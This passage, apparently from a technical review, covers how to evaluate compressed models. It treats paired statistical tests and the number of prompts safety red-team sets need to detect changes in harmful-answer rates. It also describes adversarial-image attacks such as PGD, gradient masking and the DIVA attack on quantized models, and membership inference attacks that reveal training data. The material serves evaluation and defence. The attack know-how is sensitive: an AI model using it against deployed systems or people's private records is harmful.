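Singh applies the standard to the Qwen2.5-7B comparison, with a margin of 2 points. He reports the 17.66% disagreement alongside the 0.58-point gap, and says that the comparison used 1,000 problems but needed 2,730. Even this demonstration is incomplete, because Singh doesn't report the result of an equivalence test. The 95% confidence interval for AWQ's score minus GPTQ's runs from −2.24 to +1.34 points, but the test requires the narrower 90% interval.

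The five lines also leave out the evaluation settings, which can change a score more than compression does. Singh scored one set of answers from a small, uncompressed Qwen model with two rules for reading answers, both from the same testing software. Accuracy was 23.2% under one and 56.6% under the other. The stricter rule rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. A developer who scored the original with one rule and the compressed model with the other could mistake the effect of the rules for an effect of compression. If developers released every answer, and not just whether it was right, readers could rescore both models with the same rule.

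Some disagreement also arises without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the disagreement beyond what comes from changing the serving software, restarting it or grouping the inputs differently. An evaluator can make a similar correction by running the original twice. If the two runs differ on 3% of questions, a 5% difference between the compressed model and the original looks much less alarming.

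### Detecting a difference, showing equivalence and showing "not worse"

An evaluator can use paired results to answer three different questions: whether the models differ at all, whether they are within m points of each other in either direction, and whether the compressed model is at most m points worse than the original.

McNemar's test is the usual way to look for a difference. It uses only the pairs that disagree, as *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for surgeons, explains. In the invented table at the start of this section, the test compares the 50 losses with the 40 gains and ignores the other 910 questions. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the test finds no significant difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version that tests only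 whether the compressed model is worse.

Finding no difference between two models does not show that they are equivalent, since a short enough test would find no difference between almost any two models. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) stresses the same point for medical studies. To show equivalence within a margin m, the evaluator has to rule out both that the compressed model is worse by m or more and that it is better by m or more. With a 5% error rate for each, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

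For the invented table, the interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6 points. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. If the test had 4,000 questions, with 200 losses and 160 gains, the net change would still be −1 point, but the interval would narrow to between −1.8 and −0.2 points. The evaluator could then say that the compressed model is both measurably worse and equivalent within 2 points.

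*NOLLI* (2026) presents a set of puzzles in English and Korean and sets an equivalence margin of 10 points between the two languages. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models tested for equivalence passed. The strength of this evidence depends on the margin, and 10 points would be very generous for comparing a compressed model with its original.

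Most people who adopt a compressed model wouldn't mind if it were better than the original, so they need a "not worse" test, which medical statisticians call a non-inferiority test. *Through the looking glass* explains that in drug trials, the new treatment passes if the whole interval lies above −m, so only the lower end matters. For a harmful-answer rate, where higher is worse, the evaluator instead checks that the upper end is below +m.

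### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions needed for a "not worse" test depends on the disagreement rate, p_d. If each loss is scored as −1, each gain as +1 and every other question as 0, the average score is the net change in accuracy. When the true net change is zero, each score has variance p_d, because losses and gains both square to 1. The average over n questions then has a standard error of √(p_d/n).

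The compressed model passes if its observed net change is at least z₁₋α standard errors above −m. To limit the chance of passing a model that is really worse by m to 5%, the evaluator sets z₁₋α at 1.645. A model with no true change will pass 80% of the time if zero lies another 0.842 standard errors higher. This second number is z₁₋β, and the 80% is the test's power. The distance from −m to zero is therefore:

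m = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β) × √(p_d/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = ((z₁₋α + z₁₋β) × √p_d / m)²

With 10% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, the evaluator needs n = (2.486 × 0.316 / 0.02)², or about 1,546 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples this to about 6,200. The evaluator also needs about 6,200 questions if the margin stays at 2 points but the compressed model is really 1 point worse, because only 1 point then separates the true loss from the margin.

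The formula doesn't account for how hard the questions are. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions, because Singh's median disagreement rate was 4.8% for GPQA and 14.0% for MMLU. At a 2-point margin, the formula gives 749 questions for GPQA and 2,164 for MMLU. An evaluator who treated the two models' MMLU results as unrelated samples instead of pairing them would need 7,727.

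Singh uses this formula for equivalence in both directions, where it gives too few questions. In an appendix, Singh justifies the one-sided value for α but makes no matching adjustment for β. An unchanged model can fail an equivalence test at either end of the interval, so the evaluator has to divide the 20% chance of failure between the two ends. When the true difference is zero, Shieh replaces z₁₋β with z₁₋β/₂, which is 1.282, and this raises the required number of questions by about 39%. With Singh's numbers, an unchanged model would pass the equivalence test only about 60% of the time.

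The requirements for the three kinds of test, with 10% disagreement and 80% power, are:

| What the evaluator wants to show | Sum of z values | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The compressed model is not worse by more than 2 points | 1.645 + 0.842 | 1,546 |
| The models differ, when the true difference is 2 points | 1.960 + 0.842 | 1,963 |
| The models are within 2 points in either direction | 1.645 + 1.282 | 2,141 |

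The correction changes one result of the audit. With Singh's formula, the GPTQ paper's 1,838 questions are enough only if the disagreement rate is near the lower end of the plausible range. With the corrected formula, the test needs about 1,890 to 6,000 questions over the same range, so it is slightly too small even at the lower end. The other ten tests are still large enough. If the audit had applied a "not worse" test, which is closer to what most of these developers need to show, Singh's original numbers would still be valid.

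All of these calculations need a disagreement rate, and Singh's rates come only from accuracy benchmarks. An evaluator planning a refusal test has to measure disagreement on a pilot set first. The method also needs a yes-or-no score for every item. For a graded score, such as harmfulness from 1 to 5, the variance of the differences between the two models' scores replaces p_d.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

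An evaluator with a fixed set of questions can turn the calculation around and ask how large a difference the test could detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give an upper bound for the smallest difference that a paired test of n questions will detect with the chosen power:

smallest detectable difference ≤ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) × √(p_d/n)

The bound uses α/2 because the test is for a change in either direction. With 10% disagreement, a 5% false-positive rate (α) and 80% power, the bound is 8.9 percentage points for 100 questions and 4.0 for 500. The evaluator may still detect smaller differences but can't count on it.

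Zhuang and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four models on four benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. None of the 16 changes in accuracy reached 4.0 points, the smallest change a test of that size can reliably detect at an assumed 10% disagreement between versions. The largest was a drop of 3.2 points for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun interpretation. That drop would be detectable at 5% disagreement, where the bound falls to 2.8 points, but the actual rate is unknown because Zhuang and colleagues didn't keep the question-by-question results. Singh's median disagreement for WinoGrande was 9.2%, which would put the bound at 3.8 points. If OPT-2.7B is typical, the test was too small to detect a 3.2-point drop reliably.

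The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the rounding. Zhuang and colleagues tried three prompt templates on MMLU, with only 50 questions per template, and each model's accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points across them.

### Rare harmful answers

When a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, an evaluator has very few harmful answers to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the power of eight safety test sets to detect a halving of that rate, from 1% to 0.5%. HarmBench, a widely used set, has 400 prompts, so the expected counts are 4 harmful answers from one model and 2 from the other, which gives a power of 18.7%. Reaching 80% would require about 3,679 prompts for each model, more than any of the eight sets contains. The power is the same for an increase from 0.5% to 1%, so HarmBench would usually fail to detect that a compressed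 model had doubled its original's harmful-answer rate from 0.5% to 1%.

Kaur's calculation is for an unpaired test, which treats the two models' results as unrelated samples. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt could reduce the required sample size, but only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the disagreement between two medical tests that also apply here. If the models' harmful-answer rates are p₀ and p₁, the share of prompts on which they disagree ranges from |p₁ − p₀|, when one model's failures include all of the other's, to p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁, when the failures overlap only by chance.

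For rates of 0.5% and 1%, the range is 0.5% to 1.49%. The table gives the number of prompts a paired test would need for 80% power, using a normal approximation and the same one-sided 5% error rate as Kaur.

| Overlap between the two models' failures | Disagreement rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The compressed model fails wherever the original does | 0.5% | about 1,230 |
| Partial overlap | 1.0% | about 2,470 |
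| Overlap only by chance | 1.49% | about 3,680 |

Pairing could therefore cut the requirement to a third or leave it unchanged. A compressed model probably shares most of its original's weaknesses, so some reduction seems likely, but the evaluator won't know how much until they measure the disagreement.

Even in the best case, where every change is from a safe answer to a harmful one, 400 prompts are too few to detect the doubling reliably. The evaluator would expect only two such changes, but an exact one-sided McNemar test needs at least five to reach significance at the 5% level. The chance of seeing five or more is about 5%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kaur's 18.7%, which comes from an approximate test, but both mean that the evaluator would usually miss the doubling.

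The margin also needs to suit the harmful-answer rate. At 1% disagreement, the formula for a "not worse" test with a 2-point margin gives only 155 prompts, but that margin would allow a harmful-answer rate of 1% to triple. The formula also relies on a normal approximation that is poor when the evaluator expects one or two disagreements in total. A half-point margin is more meaningful at this rate, and it raises the requirement to about 2,470 prompts. If the harmful-answer rate, the disagreement and the margin were all ten times smaller, the evaluator would need ten times as many prompts.

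Setting an upper bound on a compressed model's rate of harmful answers is easier than comparing that rate with the original's. Kaur notes that a model with a true rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts. If a compressed model gives no harmful answers to HarmBench's 400 prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate on such prompts is below about 0.75%. That may be enough to decide whether to release the model, but it doesn't show that compression left the risk unchanged, since the rate could have risen from 0.1% to 0.7% and still be below the bound.

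Adding prompts helps less if they resemble each other. For prompts that come in families, such as rewordings of one request, Kaur gives the standard correction of dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, HarmBench's 400 prompts would carry about as much information as 211 independent ones. Sampling several answers to each prompt raises the same problem. For an attacker who adapts each attempt to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, so ten campaigns of 100 messages against each model give ten trials per model.

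## Adversarial images against pruned and quantized classifiers

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-studied case, the input is a photograph, the model is a classifier that picks one of a fixed set of labels, and the change is too small for a person to notice. Researchers have tested pruned and quantized classifiers against such images for years, and several found the compressed model harder to fool than its original. Some of these results may be genuine, but others reflect an attack that worked poorly on the compressed model.

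An attacker who searches for failures can find ones that a fixed test set would almost certainly miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. Testing it on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

### Perturbation budgets and distance measures

A test has to limit how much the attacker may change, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. An altered image x′ counts only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image and D is one of three common distance measures:

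- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing three pixels by 0.4 gives an L0 distance of 3, an L2 distance of 0.69 and an L∞ distance of 0.4. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives distances of 10,000, 1.0 and 0.01 respectively. A model may be robust to one kind of change but not the other, so evaluators often test with several measures. They usually write L∞ budgets as fractions of 255, because most digital images have 256 levels of brightness. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to eight levels.

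Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers aren't bound by these limits and can make larger or stranger changes. They defend the tests by arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

The usual measure of success is attacked accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Ideally the evaluator would find the worst possible change to each image within the budget, but this is rarely feasible for a large network. Instead, they run an attack algorithm such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

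x_next = clip(x_now + α × sign(g))

Here g is the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error. The attack moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that increases the error, and "clip" brings the image back within the budget.

When an attack fails on an image, a different change might still have fooled the model. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and it may be further from that figure for one model than for the other. Suppose two models classify every unaltered image correctly, and each can be fooled on half of the images by some change within the budget. If the attack finds such a change for 95% of those images on the original model and 60% on the compressed one, the measured accuracies will be 52.5% and 70%. The compressed model will appear 17.5 percentage points more robust, although the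 two are equally vulnerable.

### How to test a claim of robustness

The advice Carlini and colleagues wrote for researchers who propose defences also applies to compression, although compression isn't a defence, as Merkle and colleagues acknowledge in their pruning study. The claim that a compressed model is no easier to fool than its original covers all attacks within the budget, so one failed attack is weak support for it.

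The evaluator should first state a threat model precise enough that an experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the system works, because its design is unlikely to stay secret. The evaluator should then adapt the attack to the model under test, since the default settings of published attacks were tuned on other models. Evaluators who try to do this often still fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests.

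Some simple checks can reveal an attack that isn't working. Accuracy under attack shouldn't rise as the attacker's budget grows, because a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does. With a very large budget, accuracy should approach zero. Taking more steps shouldn't weaken the attack, and an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who can only send queries.

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) tests pruned networks against attacks with different numbers of steps. One network's accuracy under attack was 28.9% after 7 steps, 27.9% after 10, 26.2% after 20 and 25.4% after 40. The steady decline suggests that the attack was working properly, but it also shows that the 10-step attack used for the study's main results overstated this network's accuracy under attack by at least 2.5 percentage points.

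### Attacks on pruned networks

In one of the more careful tests of pruning, Merkle and colleagues (2021) adapted each attack to the pruned network under test. They used four network designs, ranging from a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits to ResNet18, an 18-layer network that classifies photographs into ten categories. They ran three attacks, one for each distance measure, at four budgets each.

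The nine pruning methods combined three options for what to remove with three ways of selecting it. The researchers removed single weights, small blocks of weights called kernels, or whole filters, which are groups of kernels that together detect one feature. They selected the smallest ones in the whole network, the smallest ones in each layer, or random ones. At each stage they trained the network until it stopped improving, removed half of the remaining weights and trained it again. They tested seven compression rates, from 1 (no pruning) to 64, and made just over 3,000 measurements in all.

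The table shows ResNet18's accuracy after the researchers removed the smallest individual weights across the whole network. At a compression rate of 16, one weight in 16 remains.

| Attack and budget | Original | Rate 2 | Rate 4 | Rate 8 | Rate 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.57% | 86.21% | 86.58% | 86.82% | 86.01% |
| L0, 70 pixels | 47.66% | 48.44% | 46.17% | 38.67% | 25.08% |
| L2, 15 | 47.73% | 46.41% | 48.20% | 47.27% | 39.06% |
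| L∞, 0.5/255 | 55.23% | 56.88% | 56.25% | 52.42% | 42.81% |
| L∞, 1/255 | 34.77% | 37.73% | 34.69% | 25.78% | 15.78% |

When heavily pruned, at a rate of 16, the network was slightly more accurate than the original on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell by about 23 points under the 70-pixel attack and 19 points under the stronger L∞ attack. A developer who measured accuracy only on unaltered images would have missed this damage.

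Merkle and colleagues describe rates of 2 and 4 as "sweet spots", where the network is smaller and about as robust as before. Across all 12 combinations of attack and budget, a rate of 2 lowered accuracy under attack by at most 1.33 points and raised it by as much as 3.36. They report the same pattern for the other three designs.

The claim that mild pruning improves robustness is less certain. The researchers attacked ResNet18 on only 256 images, so each image accounts for 0.39 points. If two networks disagree on 10% of the images, the smallest reliably detectable difference between them is about 5.5 points, according to the formula that Zhuang and colleagues use. Averaging over five training runs, as this study did, would reduce it to about 2.5 points at best. Most of the gains at rates of 2 and 4 are smaller than that. The pruned networks also received extra training that the original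 did not, so a fairer baseline would be the original trained for the same extra time without pruning.

The L2 attack results are harder to explain because some pruned networks were more robust than the original even at high compression rates, especially when the researchers removed whole filters. Merkle and colleagues call this intriguing and ask for further research. Their paper lists one set of settings for the L2 attack, which may have suited some networks better than others. Retuning the attack for each heavily pruned network would test this explanation.

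### Why quantized networks can seem to resist attacks

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, obtained much more striking results for quantization. They trained five ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, to recognize 31 kinds of office object, then rounded the networks' weights and activations to 8 bits. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under two attacks at the larger of two budgets, with the original network's score first and the quantized network's second. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack uses gradients, while the salt-and-pepper attack adds random black and white specks and needs no gradients.

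| Network | No attack | C&W | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.61% / 88.26% | 0.00% / 87.90% | 31.67% / 44.84% |
| ResNet-34 | 90.39% / 89.32% | 0.71% / 88.97% | 50.89% / 46.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.04% / 87.19% | 0.00% / 87.54% | 42.35% / 58.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.39% / 89.68% | 0.36% / 86.48% | 64.41% / 61.92% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.75% / 88.26% | 0.36% / 88.61% | 65.12% / 58.72% |

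The C&W attack sharply reduced the accuracy of every original network but barely affected the quantized ones. The quantized ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were even slightly more accurate under attack than without it, so the attack almost certainly failed to work on the quantized networks. The quantized ResNet-18 scored exactly 87.90% under two gradient-based attacks at both budgets, although the tenfold larger budget should have made the attacks more effective. Under the salt-and-pepper attack, quantization helped two networks and hurt three.

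Shen and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer guide an attacker towards the changes that would fool it. When a network rounds its activations, a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded values the same. The gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change might push several values to the next step and alter the answer. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) says gradient masking gives "a false sense of security". Rounding only the weights doesn't mask the gradients, because the output still varies smoothly with the input.

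An attacker can target a quantized model without its exact gradients by using a smooth approximation of the rounding, by relying only on the model's answers, or by making the images on a full-precision copy and trying them on the quantized model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks exist, but their software couldn't calculate gradients through the quantized networks, so they tested those networks with only three of their seven attacks. Two of those three normally depend on gradients.

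Attack images made on a full-precision copy are useful as an additional attack, but they aren't a fair test on their own, because the compressed model never faces an attack designed for it. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) reports figures for the reverse case, in which PGD attacks designed for three quantized image classifiers fooled them on 98.4% to 98.7% of images. For 30.2% to 50.9% of the images, depending on the design, the attack fooled the quantized model while the original still answered correctly. Judged on these images alone, the originals would have looked far more robust than they were. Using only images made for the originals could give the quantized models a similar advantage.

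Reusing the original's attack settings can also make the compressed model look more robust than it is, because a step size that works well on a smooth network may be too small to change the output of one whose values are rounded. The safest approach is to retune the attack for each model, test each model on adversarial images made against both, and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds.

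Attacking a compressed model directly sometimes lowers its accuracy about as much as using an attack made on the original. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit versions of networks that interpret brain signals. One of them had an accuracy of 22.57% under a direct attack and 22.78% under an attack made on its full-precision version. Gradient masking was therefore probably not protecting this network, which was about as vulnerable as the full-precision version, whose accuracy under attack was 22.83%.

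Shen and colleagues also compared quantization with pruning and distillation. Networks distilled from larger ones did far better than the pruned networks. Under the stronger PGD attack, a ResNet-18 distilled from ResNet-34 kept 61.92% accuracy, compared with 1.78% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Under the salt-and-pepper attack, which doesn't use gradients, the accuracies were 61.57% and 31.67%, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

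Shen and colleagues recommend quantization over pruning and distillation when a network needs to shrink only to a quarter of its size. But they describe the comparison of attack results as "not quite fair", because the compressed networks had different architectures. A problem at least as serious is that the quantized networks faced fewer attacks than the pruned and distilled ones, which faced all seven. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini likens such comparisons to ranking two networks by their scores on different datasets, one much easier than the other. Shen and colleagues have firmer evidence that quantized networks stay accurate on photographs from a new source, where accuracy fell by only about 1.2 points on average. That test involved no attacker, so gradient masking could not have affected it.

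### Bit-width and quantization method

In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They quantized four network designs during training, using three methods at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. They attacked the networks with PGD, the single-step attack FGSM, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and adjusts its own step size. They left out 12 of the 48 quantized networks, most of them at 2 bits, because those networks failed to train properly.

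The table shows results for ResNet18 with one of the methods, DoReFa. Both attack columns use the smallest budget, which for PGD was 0.5/255. The "any attack" column counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The last column averages accuracy over 15 kinds of natural damage to the image, such as blur, fog and sensor noise.

| Bits | No attack | PGD | Any attack | Natural damage |
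|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (original) | 71.06% | 13.96% | 1.30% | 32.78% |
| 8 | 71.51% | 13.03% | 1.49% | 31.70% |
| 4 | 70.60% | 19.39% | 2.86% | 30.88% |
| 2 | 62.31% | 26.61% | 5.55% | 23.30% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantized networks are more robust to adversarial images, especially at lower bit-widths. Their results support this only narrowly. The 2-bit network was 12.7 points more accurate than the original under PGD. When all attacks were counted, the gap was only 4.3 points, and both networks failed on more than 94% of images. With medium and large attack budgets, accuracy fell almost to zero. The 8-bit network was slightly less accurate than the original under PGD.

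The choice of attack also affected which quantization method looked best. At 2 bits, a ResNet18 quantized with LSQ scored 33.01% under PGD, while the DoReFa version scored 26.61%. When every attack counted, DoReFa scored 5.55% and LSQ 3.73%, so an evaluator who ran only PGD would have chosen the method that was weaker overall.

Every quantized network did worse than its original on naturally damaged images. This doesn't disprove the gains against attackers, since random noise and a deliberate search can expose different weaknesses. But a developer who chose 2 bits for robustness would gain only a little against a very limited attacker and lose 9.5 points of accuracy in poor conditions, which users are likely to meet much more often than such an attacker.

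### Retraining after compression

Developers usually retrain a pruned network to recover lost accuracy, and sometimes do the same after quantization. This retraining can affect robustness far more than compression itself. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) quantized an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 8 bits. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. The quantized network scored 85.64% on unaltered images from a standard ten-category set and 58.08% under attack.

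Ordinary retraining raised clean accuracy to 90.75% but reduced accuracy under attack to 3.98%. Adversarial retraining gave 84.31% clean accuracy and 57.23% accuracy under attack. The pattern was similar after pruning, where accuracy under attack was 35.31% before retraining, 3.26% after ordinary retraining and 57.13% after adversarial retraining. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have judged ordinary retraining a success.

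An evaluator who compared only the original model with the final quantized one could attribute damage from retraining, or benefits from adversarial retraining, to quantization. Applying the same retraining to the original would separate the effects of retraining from those of quantization.

A fair comparison also needs a well-trained uncompressed baseline. For one network design on a 100-category dataset, Thorsteinsson and colleagues found that a pruned and adversarially retrained network had 11.88% accuracy under attack, while the uncompressed, adversarially trained network had only 3.09%. They acknowledge that their adversarial training was not optimal on this dataset, so the pruned network's lead may partly reflect a poorly trained baseline.

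To make the comparison between pruning and quantization fairer, the study used settings that gave similar clean accuracy, removing 80% of the weights in one case and rounding to 8 bits in the other. But it chose these settings using a small network and pictures of clothing. The methods were no longer evenly matched on the network design used in the 100-category test, where clean accuracy after adversarial retraining was 49.46% with quantization and 38.57% with pruning.

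### When two measures of robustness disagree

Clean accuracy also complicates the choice of metric. Suppose an original model classifies 80% of images correctly before an attack and 40% during it, while the compressed model manages 70% and 38%. Attacked accuracy has fallen by 2 points, so the compressed model looks worse. Many evaluators instead report the attack success rate on images that the model first classified correctly, which is

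(clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) / clean accuracy

if the attack never corrects a mistake. This gives (80 − 40)/80, or 50%, for the original and (70 − 38)/70, or 45.7%, for the compressed model, so now the compressed model looks better. Xiao and colleagues report the same ratio alongside attacked accuracy.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Attacked accuracy includes mistakes the model would have made anyway, so it is more useful to someone who will rely on the model's answers during an attack. Attack success rate counts only the mistakes the attack causes, so a model can improve on this measure by misclassifying difficult images before they are attacked.

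The two success rates also come from different sets of images. Out of 1,000 images, the original classifies 800 correctly and the compressed model 700. Suppose the 700 are all among the 800. If the 400 successful attacks on the original include all 100 images that only the original classifies correctly, the attack's success rate against it on the shared 700 is 300/700, or 42.9%, which is lower than the 45.7% against the compressed model. If they include none of those 100, the rate is 400/700, or 57.1%, which is higher. Readers therefore can't determine from the published percentages which model is more robust on the images that both classify correctly.

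The first case may be closer to the truth, since compression tends to change predictions that the original model made by a narrow margin, and these should also be the easiest for an attacker to change. Evaluators can settle this by also reporting attack success on the images that both models classify correctly before the attack.

Shen and colleagues' results show the same disagreement. Removing about four-fifths of ResNet-34 reduced its clean accuracy from 90.75% to 75.44%, and its accuracy under a weak PGD attack from 76.51% to 71.17%. By the formula above, the attack success rate fell from 15.7% to 5.7%. This makes the pruned network look almost three times as hard to attack, even though it gives more wrong answers both with and without the attack.

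### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't settled whether quantization makes a classifier harder to fool. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) again found that 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than 32-bit ones when the attacker could make only small changes to pixels. The advantage didn't extend to adversarial patches, which concentrate the change in one area, like a sticker. Patches made for the 32-bit network also worked well on the 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions.

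*Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes a study by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on small devices withstood some attacks better than their full-precision versions. These attacks used only the networks' outputs, so missing gradients can't be the whole explanation. But the paper criticizes the study for using existing attacks without adapting them to the hardware. An attack that relies on small changes in confidence scores might also work less well when rounding makes the scores less precise.

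*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that a network with 80% of its weights removed beat the unpruned one at nearly every attack strength on two image datasets. The result may not carry over to ordinary pruning, because the method chooses which weights to remove so that the network handles unfamiliar kinds of image. Other researchers design pruning methods to preserve robustness, but *Two is Better than One* (2025) concludes that these haven't fully resolved the trade-off between size and robustness.

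Present evidence suggests that 8-bit rounding and mild pruning change a classifier's vulnerability only slightly, so a large improvement may mean the attack is faulty. The danger of heavy pruning is better established for ordinary pruning methods. The apparent benefit of very low bit-widths is mostly limited to attacks that make small changes to the image, and it needs testing with attacks adapted to the rounding.

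### Images that fool only the compressed model

All of these studies score each model separately, which can miss images that the compressed model misclassifies but the original classifies correctly. Hao and colleagues built an attack called DIVA to look for such images. They tested it on ImageNet photographs that every model had classified correctly beforehand, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

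When the attacker had both models, DIVA fooled the quantized model but not the original on 92.3% to 97% of images, depending on the network design. PGD did so on 30.2% to 50.9%. Against pruned models, DIVA's rate was 98% to 100%. An attacker who had only the quantized model still succeeded on 71.1% to 96.2% of images.

Neither clean accuracy nor the usual attack tests would have revealed the problem. The quantized models' clean accuracy was 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points below the originals', and they disagreed with the originals on 6.3% to 8.1% of unaltered images. DIVA's success rate against the quantized models alone was 1.7 to 3.6 points lower than PGD's, so an evaluator looking for the strongest attack on those models would have discarded it.

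Whether both models fail on the same image matters because companies often use the original model to investigate problems. If a customer of the hypothetical phone app reported a misread photograph, an engineer might try it on the 16-bit server model, see the right answer and close the complaint. To measure this risk, an evaluator can run both models on images made to attack the compressed one and count the four combinations of right and wrong answers, using the same two-by-two table that shows disagreement on ordinary questions.

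Adversarial training offers some protection. When Hao and colleagues quantized an adversarially trained ResNet50, the joint failure rate was 10.5% under PGD and 12.8% under DIVA, although DIVA was more effective after further tuning.

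## Training-data leakage from pruned and quantized networks

A network can reveal whose records it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on the diagnostic records of cancer patients. An attacker who can show that a person's record was among them learns that the person has cancer.

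Compression could raise or lower the risk of training-data leakage. Rounding or removing weights may discard some of what the network has stored about individual records, but the retraining that often follows may make the network memorize those records more thoroughly.

### How an attacker infers membership

Networks tend to be more confident about records from their training data than about new ones. An attacker can exploit this by setting a threshold, such as 95% confidence, and calling every record above it a member. Choosing the threshold is hard because the attacker doesn't know which records are members and so can't check any guesses.

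Attackers use shadow models to infer whether a record was in the target network's training data. They collect data that resembles the training data, train their own networks on part of it, and compare how those networks respond to records they were trained on and records they were not. They use these comparisons to set a threshold or train a small classifier, which they then apply to the target network's responses.

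Applying one rule to all records works badly when some are easier to classify than others. A network may be 99% confident about an ordinary cat photograph outside its training data, but only 60% confident about a strange photograph in it. Per-example attacks therefore take into account how confident networks usually are about the particular record. *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known attack of this kind, which Carlini, Chien and others published in 2022. The attacker trains some reference models with the record and others without it, then checks which group the target resembles. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record.

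In these studies, black-box attackers see only the network's outputs, usually the probability of each label, as the hypothetical company's API customers do. White-box attackers also have the weights, as do people with the company's model on their phones. They can calculate how much the weights would change with further training on a record, and that change tends to be small for records the network has already learned.

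### Why average accuracy can hide exposed people

Attack accuracy is the share of records that the attacker correctly classifies as members or non-members of the training data. If half of the records are members, guessing gives 50%. Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A is slightly better than guessing on every record, while attack B recognizes 100 members with certainty and guesses on the rest.

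| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members called members | 525 | 550 |
| Non-members called members | 475 | 500 |
| Attack accuracy | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Members found when the attacker accepts 10 false alarms | 14 | 109 |

Someone using attack B can name 100 members and be right every time, even though the attack's accuracy is only 52.5%. The last row gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is 1.4% for attack A and 10.9% for attack B. To measure it, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members, then counts the members it catches. Researchers have increasingly asked for this figure since the 2022 paper by Carlini, Chien and others, because a low average does not protect the few people whose membership is obvious.

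Fu and colleagues found a wider gap on a real network. Two black-box attacks, SAMIA and RMIA, were both 87.1% accurate against the same uncompressed image classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, RMIA, a per-example attack, identified 51.8% of members, while SAMIA identified 2.2%. A third attack, C-MIA, was 85.2% accurate but identified only 0.7% of members, less than the 1% that random guessing would identify.

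Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high. If half of the people an attacker checks are members, 98% of the people RMIA flags would be members. If only 1,000 out of a million are members, the same attack would correctly flag 518 people and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 5% of those flagged would be members. The evaluator should choose a false-positive rate that suits the number of people an attacker might check.

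### Leakage after quantization

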